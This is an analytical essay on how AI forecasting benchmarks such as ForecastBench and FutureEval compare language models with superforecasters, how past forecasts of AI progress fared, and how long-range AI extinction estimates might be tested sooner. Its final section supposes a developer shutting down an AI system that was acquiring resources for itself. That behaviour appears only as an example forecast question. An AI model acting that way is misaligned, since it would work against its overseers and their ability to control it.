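As of December 2026, the longest fixed lead time at which language models have a scored record on live questions is one year, on ForecastBench. The benchmark (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns public data into questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Forecasters answer each question for eight dates: 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days ahead, and three, five and ten years ahead. This design is close to ideal for a skill curve, because the questions are the same at every lead time and none settles early.

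ForecastBench began collecting forecasts in 2024, so its first three-year forecasts come due in 2027, its first five-year ones in 2029 and its first ten-year ones in 2034. It also uses questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a few of those from 2024 may have settled after more than two years. But they would be a poor sample for judging skill, because they would include only the questions that happened to stay open that long.

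There is little evidence even on one-year forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the questions have settled and that those skew towards the shortest lead times. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the skew follows from ForecastBench's design, because each round's seven-day forecasts settle almost a year before its one-year forecasts. An average over settled questions therefore mostly reflects short-range skill.

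Other live tests are shorter still. All the questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament, for example, settled between January and May. Long records also cover only old models. The existing one-year results come from models available by late 2025, and a model released in autumn 2026 can't have a settled one-year forecast before autumn 2027.

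## What the AI forecasting leaderboards measure

Claims that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters rest mainly on two public comparisons, ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval tournament series. In both, almost all the forecasts that count towards a new competitor's ranking are made only weeks or months ahead.

### How ForecastBench builds a score

Every two weeks ForecastBench releases 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from public statistics. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives the example of whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold the 400-metre medley world record in a month. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The overall score is the simple average of the scores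 on the two halves.

Competitors answer each dataset question at the eight fixed lead times, from a week to ten years, but give only one forecast on each market question. Karger and colleagues originally scored unsettled market questions against the latest crowd forecast. The main leaderboard now seems to count only settled ones, since Dominus could reproduce the superforecasters' published market score from those alone. This brings back the problem of early settlement, because the Mars question can count before its deadline only if somebody lands.

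Competitors who join in different years answer different questions, so ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 30% and the answer was "yes", the difficulty is 0.49. A forecaster who said 40% has a Brier score of 0.36 and an adjusted score of −0.13, where lower is better.

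Dataset questions have no market price, so the analysts fit a model in which

Brier score = forecaster's effect + question's effect + random error

and treat the question's effect as its difficulty. This allows a comparison between forecasters who never answered the same question, provided that others link them. Suppose superforecasters beat an old AI model by 0.03 on the questions of 2024, and a new model beats the same old model by 0.03 on this year's. The method then rates the new model and the superforecasters as equal. In practice the chain has several links, because ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate difficulty a year after its training cutoff.

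The chain is reliable only if the gap between any two forecasters is about the same on every question, but the gap could easily vary with lead time. If a new model is better than the old one at 30 days but no better at a year, the adjustment still credits it with the full advantage.

Since March 2026 the main published figure has been the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

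Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

A forecaster who always says 50% gets an index of 50%, and one with perfect foresight gets 100%. The superforecasters' adjusted Brier score at the time, 0.086, became an index of 70.6%. That is the score of someone who gives 70.6% to every event that happens and 29.4% to every event that doesn't, not the percentage of questions the superforecasters got right.

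The post announcing the index called it strictly proper, but a reader pointed out that taking a square root breaks that property. The Forecasting Research Institute agreed and published a correction, explaining that the ranking is unaffected because a lower average Brier score always gives a higher index.

Index values from different months are also not comparable, because ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty of all the questions before taking the square root, and that average changes. The superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions is −0.0173. In April 2026 the average difficulty was about 0.056, which gave them an index of 80.3. By August the average difficulty had risen to 0.077 and their index had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts.

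### How much long lead times count

A new system first appears on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, once at least 225 of them have settled. That usually takes about ten days. The system joins the main leaderboard after 50 days. The table shows which lead times can make up its dataset score, assuming it enters every two-week round and all settled forecasts count equally.

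| Days since first entry | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days | 365 days | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 days |
| 50 | 67% | 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 days |
| 365 | 31% | 28% | 24% | 16% | 1% | 66 days |
| 730 | 24% | 24% | 21% | 19% | 13% | 107 days |

Market questions add some other lead times, but none longer than the time since the system entered, so a newcomer's one-year forecasts don't affect its score on the main leaderboard. After a year, they make up about 1% of the dataset half and so about 0.6% of the overall score. They reach an eighth of the dataset half only after two years, by which time newer models will have replaced the system.

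The superforecasters, by contrast, answered once, in July 2024, and their 200 questions included 110 dataset questions. All five settlement dates up to one year have now passed, which would give about 550 settled forecasts, and the leaderboard counts 521. The average lead time across those dates is 134 days. The leaderboard therefore compares human forecasts made several months ahead with a new AI system's forecasts made a couple of weeks ahead, and relies on the difficulty adjustment to make them comparable.

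Early rankings can also be unstable. Good Judgment noted that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, and only one still did in April. The 50-day wait is meant to reduce such noise, but in ForecastBench's analysis, only about 70% of those in the top quarter on market questions after 50 days stayed in the top quarter.

### The parity finding

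In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several language models with a search program. On market questions it was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. On the preliminary leaderboard, 17 entries did better than the superforecasters.

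The evidence for parity is a set of p-values. Each is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the AI system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the data can't rule out equal accuracy, but they can't establish it either. A small sample can hide a real gap, and half of the superforecasters' overall score comes from only 57 settled market questions.

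The institute listed most of these limits itself. It warned that the comparison with 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, that newly settled questions could shift the results, and that the overlapping confidence intervals are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned to question superforecasters again in autumn 2026, but no results from that round seem to have appeared by early December.

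### The market price as the zero point

Competitors see a market price in the question material, so a system can do fairly well on market questions by repeating it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. ForecastBench's own test models, which use simple prompts, have a median index of 51.5 on market questions when they don't see the price and 68.1 when they do. Submitting the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

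Dominus therefore tested whether each of the 527 competitors with at least 50 settled market questions by August 2026 had beaten the market price. With that many tests, some competitors will look significantly better or worse by luck, so Dominus applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

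That standard is slightly harsh on the competitors, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, while the price in the question material was ten days older. On questions where both prices are known, the newer one has a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084. Half of the market questions also have prices close to 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for improvement.

Without the correction, Cassi's system beat the price by 0.022 (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median beat it by 0.017 (p = 0.017). Dominus argues for testing these two separately, because others had singled them out before the analysis. That seems right for the superforecasters, who were in the comparison from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, which came to attention because it had the top score among hundreds of entries on much the same questions, so testing it on those results favours it.

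Vaticinus Research (2026), which also builds forecasting systems, measures how much a forecast adds to the market price in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*. It compares predictions based on the price alone with predictions based on both the price and a competitor's forecast. Adding language models' forecasts improved the log score by about 0.001 on average, and newer models did no better than older ones over 25 rounds. Adding superforecasters' forecasts improved it by about 0.09, but that figure comes from one round. Most of the AI entries are ForecastBench's standard test models. Systems submitted by outside teams did slightly better, although the evidence for this is fragile. A few specialised systems could therefore match superforecasters even if ordinary models add almost nothing to the price.

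When everyone answers the same questions, choosing the price as the zero point doesn't change who ranks first, because it subtracts the same amount from each competitor's average score.

### Objections from the superforecasters' side

In *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the parity claim, Good Judgment objects that the claim compares AI with people who stopped competing two years earlier. The company has a commercial interest in whether the claim is true, and some of its objections are stronger than others.

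One complaint is that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though they usually work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment says about eight people answered each question, compared with 16 or more on an ordinary commission. The superforecasters may therefore have been capable of better forecasts than these. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier results noted that the human benchmark is already a crowd median, which is usually more accurate than any one member, and that comparing it with a crowd of AI models would be fairer. Cassi's system combines several models, so its result comes closer to that comparison than GPT-4.5's did.

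Good Judgment also suspects that the leading systems simply collect market prices. Copying can't explain all of Cassi's score, because its index on market questions was 76.6 in August, while a copy of the newest price, which wasn't in the question material, scored 72.3. A system could still start from market prices and adjust them, but people did that too. Their question sheet showed the prices, and one superforecaster wrote that a price of 36% was about right.

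The company's outside evidence is a *Financial Times* comparison of forecasts of US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. Superforecasters beat the market, and the AI system only matched it. Before the September 2025 rate cut, for example, superforecasters stayed at 100% when the market was in the low 90s. That difference is worth less than 0.01 on the Brier score, and the comparison covers few questions because the US central bank makes only eight scheduled decisions a year.

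Good Judgment's criticism of the choice of questions is stronger. It cites "market questions" about whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record and whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. These require little of the judgement about unprecedented events that market questions are supposed to test. AI developers also now know where the dataset questions come from and can train for them, whereas the superforecasters of 2024 could not.

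Some people with experience of human forecasting have nonetheless been persuaded that language models can forecast well. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his earlier view that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and he now thinks they are close. He has been working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in AI forecasters being rated highly.

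### FutureEval and the professionals

FutureEval avoids the two-year gap between human and machine forecasts. Each season, ten professional forecasters paid by Metaculus, called Pros, answer about 100 of the same questions as the AI bots, and the bots can't see their forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots using the other questions, so luck on the shared questions doesn't affect which bots it tests. It then combines the Pros into one team and the bots into another, using each team's median forecast on yes/no questions.

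The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. On a yes/no question it is

100 × ln(bots' probability of the outcome / Pros' probability of the outcome)

Zero means the teams gave the same probability, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the bots say 60%, the Pros say 80% and the answer is "yes", the bots score −29. If the answer is "no", they score +69, because they gave "no" a 40% chance and the Pros gave it only 20%.

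| Season | Bots' average score against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, in relative terms. At −1.25 the shortfall is about 1%. Good Judgment wrote in July 2026 that the Pros had won every season by a large margin, but that was already out of date.

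*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap, and the last interval in the table is a rough calculation from that figure. The Pros could still be several points ahead. Four of them individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. In the spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, although Metaculus found that many of the bots' wins were larger. Winning more questions need not mean that the Pros were really ahead, because a slightly more confident team often wins by a little and occasionally loses by a lot.

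Seasons last about four months, which limits the lead time. The spring tournament ran from 7 January to 15 April, and its questions settled by the end of May, so every forecast had a lead time of less than five months. Typical questions asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Metaculus reports one average for each season and does not break it down by lead time.

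### Averaging over a question's life

FutureEval scores only the forecast that stands at one set moment soon after a question opens. In the first tournaments, Metaculus gave people one to three days to forecast before that moment. Many other competitions, including the IARPA tournament, average a forecaster's daily scores over the time a question is open. Averaging rewards people for keeping their forecasts up to date, which Good Judgment considers essential to the job, but it mixes difficult early forecasts with easy late ones.

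The border-crossing example shows how large the effect can be. With L = 0.9, the best possible forecast has a skill score of 0.08 twelve months ahead and 0.81 one month ahead. A forecaster who updates it every month for a year averages 0.33, and half of that comes from the last three forecasts. Another who makes the same twelve-month forecast and never changes it averages 0.08, though the two forecast equally well twelve months ahead. A third, who quotes the base rate until three months remain and then makes the best possible forecast each month, averages 0.17 without having shown any skill at longer range.

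Weighting each forecast in proportion to its lead time helps a little. The first forecaster's average falls from 0.33 to 0.21, but that is still well over twice their skill at twelve months. Only separate scores for each lead time would show how the three forecasters differ at twelve months.

### From months to years

The parity results are useful at short range. The best AI systems now seem to forecast about as well as the best people on yes/no questions about a statistic to be published next month or a news event this season, whereas Alexander says a superforecaster team costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. The case for using AI is strongest on questions with plenty of data or an active market.

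Matching superforecasters at those lead times is little evidence that an AI can forecast the next decade well, partly because superforecasters themselves have hardly any scored record beyond a year. Forecasters can also score well on short-range questions by finding the latest news quickly, and that news matters less for more distant outcomes.

Forecasters who disagree widely about how the world works can also get nearly the same score on short questions. The two forecasters who put an event's yearly chance at 5% and 10% were 25 points apart on a ten-year deadline. On a question about the next 30 days, they would give 0.4% and 0.9%, and their expected Brier scores would differ by about 0.00002. The gap between Cassi's system and the superforecasters on market questions was over 200 times as large, and ForecastBench still could not distinguish the two with confidence.

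## The record of forecasts about AI progress

Most of the settled forecasts about AI were made one to three years ahead. Since 2022, most have underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and similar threats. Participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Of the 172 questions, 38 had settled by mid-2025.

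Four of the settled questions asked how well AI would do on a test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability that each group had given to the result AI actually reached:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
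| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The Olympiad question overstates the error a little because forecasters predicted the year in which AI would win gold, and the question could be settled by 2025 only if AI won early. Both groups also underestimated the other three results, which don't have this problem.

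The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI partly because they expected faster progress, but the same tendency made them less accurate on some other questions. For example, making a kilogram of hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

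Individual participants did not beat two simple reference forecasts, one that assumed no change and one that continued the existing trend. Both tend to do well on slow-moving quantities and unlikely events that don't happen, which many of the questions were about. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual forecast. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but none that it beat the trend.

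The institute also checked whether participants who were more accurate on the 38 short-run questions gave different estimates of several risks by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Skill and risk estimates could still be related, because 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, and that noise pulls the measured correlation towards zero. If measured accuracy has a correlation of 0.3 with true skill, then a true correlation of 0.5 between skill and risk estimates would appear as 0.15. With 169 people, that is about the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant.

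Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more worried about AI than the superforecasters, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. The people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, so short-range questions could do little to distinguish them from everyone else.

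### The dispute over Metaculus's AI questions

In March 2023, an analysis found that Metaculus's crowd forecast scored worse on AI questions than on the site's questions overall. The crowd forecast had a Brier score of 0.237 on some of the yes/no AI questions, which led to the claim that the forecasts were "near chance". Metaculus replied in May with figures for all 64 settled yes/no questions about AI and all 88 numeric ones. It scored the numeric questions with the continuous ranked probability score, which weather forecasters use for whole ranges of values.

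| | Yes/no: Brier score | Skill | Numeric: ranked score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd forecast | 0.207 | 0.17 | 0.096 | 0.44 |
| Metaculus's algorithm | 0.182 | 0.27 | 0.103 | 0.40 |
| Reference | 0.25 | 0 | 0.172 | 0 |

The reference forecast is a constant 50% for yes/no questions and equal probability on every value in the range for numeric questions. Both are easy to beat. If 30% of the yes/no questions had settled as "yes", always forecasting 30% would have scored 0.21, and the crowd would have shown almost no skill relative to that forecast.

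Metaculus also ran a simulation in which a perfectly calibrated crowd with the same average forecasts scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The crowd's score is therefore consistent with good calibration, but that doesn't establish skill, because a forecaster who always gives the base rate is also perfectly calibrated and has no skill.

Metaculus averaged its scores over each question's life, which hides the effect of lead time. Figures from about the same period put the crowd's Brier score on AI questions at 0.205 one month before settlement (40 questions), 0.240 at six months (21) and 0.254 at one year (13). The site's algorithm scored 0.107 on the same 13 questions. Thirteen questions are too few to show whether the crowd had skill a year ahead, even though its score was slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by always answering 50%. A calibrated crowd that always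 said 20% or 80% would score 0.16 on average, and over 13 questions luck alone would typically shift that by about 0.07.

The evidence that the crowd beat the reference is stronger for numeric questions. Metaculus resampled the 88 questions and found less than a 0.1% chance that the crowd would score as low as the reference by luck. However, a 2023 study for Open Philanthropy found that forecasts on numeric questions in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress had an average log score of 0.701 when the questions closed, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on the site (higher is better). The AI questions were either harder than the rest or harder for this crowd.

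### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, 421 volunteers forecast the state of AI a year later. The newsletter AI Digest ran the survey, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, published the results.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
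| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of no change on everything except public concern, though only narrowly on SWE-bench. It was almost exactly right on two benchmarks. The revenue forecast was too low, partly because the starting figure was out of date. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold.

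Three more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' risk in cybersecurity, in biological and similar weapons, and in autonomy. The median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three questions resolved as "yes". These forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, although three questions are far too few to judge anyone.

These forecasters expected unusually fast AI progress, and half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That half scored about the same on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. As in the persuasion tournament, short-term accuracy didn't show whose long-term view was better.

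Longer public records exist but are harder to interpret. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. As with older forecasts, the share that came true isn't enough to show skill.

### Grading "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superintelligent. They considered 2027 the most likely year for this, though their median dates were somewhat later.

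In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, graded its predictions for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario would take about 18 months. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%. Most of the scenario's descriptions, such as coding assistants that work more independently, were on schedule.

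The 65% figure depends on how the grades are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, considers less informative than measures of what AI can do. It therefore averaged within categories first. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%, so the group chose the strictest of the three methods when grading its own forecasts. Self-grading involves many other choices like this. For example, progress on one important measure, the length of coding tasks AI can complete, was at 104% of the pace in one version of the group's model but 66% of the pace in its originally published graph, which contained an error.

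The scenario has looked more accurate since. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate in the autumn of 2026. They calculate from this that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive forecast from their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. The speed-up is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to three times the historical one.

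### Panels and surveys

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, graded a wider set of forecasts in October 2026. Several came from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up to collect regular predictions from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, was more optimistic than most of its members but still underestimated the pace of progress. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

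Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

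Grading December forecasts in October biases the overall tally towards the conclusion that forecasts were too slow, because by October a forecast can have proved too low but not yet too high. Questions with early "yes" answers have the same bias. But the misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are too large for this bias to explain.

The largest miss was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, it came 21 months after the survey instead of almost 30 years. However, a forecast for 2054 can be proved wrong this early only if it was too late.

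### Extrapolating time horizons

Trend forecasts beat the individuals in the persuasion tournament, and the best-known trend in AI comes from METR's measurements. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to how long the task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their METR colleagues (2025) estimated a time horizon of about 50 minutes for the best model in March 2025. They found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024.

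In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If the horizon really doubles every 3.6 months and a forecaster assumes seven, then after t months the forecast is too low by a factor of

2^(t/3.6 − t/7)

| Months after March 2025 | Forecast at 7 months | Forecast at 3.6 months | Error factor |
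|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.7 hours | 8.4 hours | 3.1 |
| 20 | 6.0 hours | 39 hours | 6.5 |
| 24 | 9.0 hours | 85 hours | 9.4 |

The error factor doubles about every seven and a half months. Unlike the border crossing, a growing quantity has no long-run average that a forecaster can use instead, so the error can grow without limit. Errors in dates grow more slowly. A forecaster who uses the seven-month rate expects every milestone to take 1.9 times as long as it does, and so predicts that one a year away will take 23 months.

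Twenty months after the first estimate, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. The horizon had therefore doubled about five times, or once every four months on average. The seven-month trend was too low by a factor of 4.5, missing roughly two of those doublings, but it was still much better than a forecast of no change, which would have missed all five.

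Forecasts depended more on the choice of growth rate than on the choice of method, and the data supported more than one rate. When METR (2026) added longer tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but its estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that update, put the current pace at about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, so the pace hadn't slowed by November. It predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cut its estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Partly for that reason, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

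The measurements are uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast from early 2026 that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, which seemed much too low a month later. The November figure on the new tasks was 27 hours, which makes the forecast look nearly right. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours on the older tasks are unreliable. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the current pace.

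Extrapolation also assumes that each doubling is about equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that for AI, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, and models would have seemed to improve unusually fast over the easier stretch. But the growth since March 2025 started at 50 minutes, beyond that stretch, so the easier tasks can't explain why growth outpaced the old trend.

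Success on long test tasks may still be a poor guide to performance on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data on how AI performs on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap is expected, since METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict, which is more worrying for trend forecasters. Forecasts can therefore underestimate progress in test scores while overestimating progress in practical usefulness, although revenue has grown faster than almost anyone expected.

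### One surprise or many

Nearly all the large errors since 2022 were underestimates of progress, but earlier ones may not have been. A July 2021 analysis of 64 settled Metaculus questions, which Open Philanthropy's study cites, found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Correcting for that apparent bias would have made forecasts for the next few years worse.

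Errors were generally larger at longer lead times. The median forecasts for 2025, made one year ahead, were close on most benchmarks. Superforecasters predicting almost three years ahead gave the actual results an average probability of about 10%. But the two groups answered different questions, and the group forecasting 2025 was unusually optimistic about AI. The arithmetic of doubling times is better evidence that lead time matters, because it holds the forecaster and the quantity fixed.

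The errors were also far from independent. In the persuasion tournament, the same improvements in language models raised all four scores. Multiplying the four ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, but that treats the results as separate events. If they amount to a single event, the odds are only about 3 to 1.

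The forecasts for 2025 and 2026 were also closely linked. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older rate. Forecasters who expected it to continue would have been about right on mathematics, coding and time horizons, while those who expected it to fall back would have been too low on all three. By the formula for correlated errors, 20 forecasts whose errors have an average correlation of 0.5 give about as much evidence as two independent ones. Having been right about AI since 2024 is therefore roughly as impressive as one or two good calls on important questions.

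The next batch of tournament questions settles in 2030, about eight years after the forecasts. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to one.

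## Testing distant AI risk predictions on nearer events

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) defines this as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, with AI as the direct or proximate cause. The experts' estimate is about eight times the superforecasters', but the outcome in 2100 will provide almost no evidence about which was better.

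### One question where hundreds are needed

Suppose the experts are right, and imagine many independent questions like this one, each with a true chance of 3%. On each, the experts' expected Brier score beats the superforecasters' by (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007. Luck on a single question shifts the gap between their scores by about 0.009, thirteen times as much. Averaging over n questions shrinks the luck by √n, so the expected gap reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, at

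n = 1.96² × 4 × 0.03 × 0.97 / (0.03 − 0.0038)² ≈ 650

The log score separates small probabilities more sharply and needs about 375 questions. Even with that many, the measured gap would fall short of significance by chance about half the time. An 80% chance of a significant result requires roughly twice as many questions.

The extinction forecasts provide only one question on which to compare the two groups. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of survival and the experts gave it 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by 1.03 to 1. A reader who had trusted both groups equally would then move to 50.7% for the superforecasters. Extinction would favour the experts by nearly eight to one, but no one would be left to use that evidence.

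### Converting between years, decades and centuries

Estimates of AI risk have different deadlines, so comparing them usually requires converting them to the same time period. The 3% figure covers the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 1 in 2,600 a year, and the superforecasters' figure would be about 1 in 20,500 a year. The formula for deadline questions, 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ, can be used for this conversion, but many people just multiply or divide by the number of periods.

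| Risk per decade | Multiplied by ten | Compounded over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 50% | 40% |
| 10% | 100% | 65% |
| 20% | 200% | 89% |

Multiplying a short-term risk by the number of periods gives a good estimate of the long-term risk when the risks are small, but can give absurd results when they are large. Dividing a long-term risk has the same problem. For example, a constant risk that adds up to 50% over a century is about 6.7% per decade, not 5%.

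Compounding can also mislead when the forecaster doesn't know the yearly rate. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the risk is zero or 2% a year. Their ten-year risk is 9.1%. Compounding that figure over ten decades gives 62%, but their risk over a century is 43%, because each decade without a disaster makes it more likely that the risk was always zero. A single yearly rate also can't describe uneven risk, as when someone expects superintelligence around 2030 and puts most of the century's risk in a few years.

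### Deriving nearer consequences

Views about AI risk in 2100 can be tested sooner if they imply different things about 2030. Suppose one view gives a 40% chance that by 2030 a developer will have to shut down an expensive AI system because it was acquiring resources for itself, and a rival view gives 10%. A reader starts with 50% trust in each view. If the event happens, trust in the first view rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. If it doesn't, trust in the first view falls to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9), or 40%. A reader who started with 10% trust in the first view would move to 31% after the event.

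The estimate of the distant risk moves much less. If the first view implies a 3% chance of extinction and the second 0.38%, a reader who gives the two views equal weight starts with an estimate of 1.7%, raises it to 2.5% if the event happens and lowers it to 1.4% if it doesn't.

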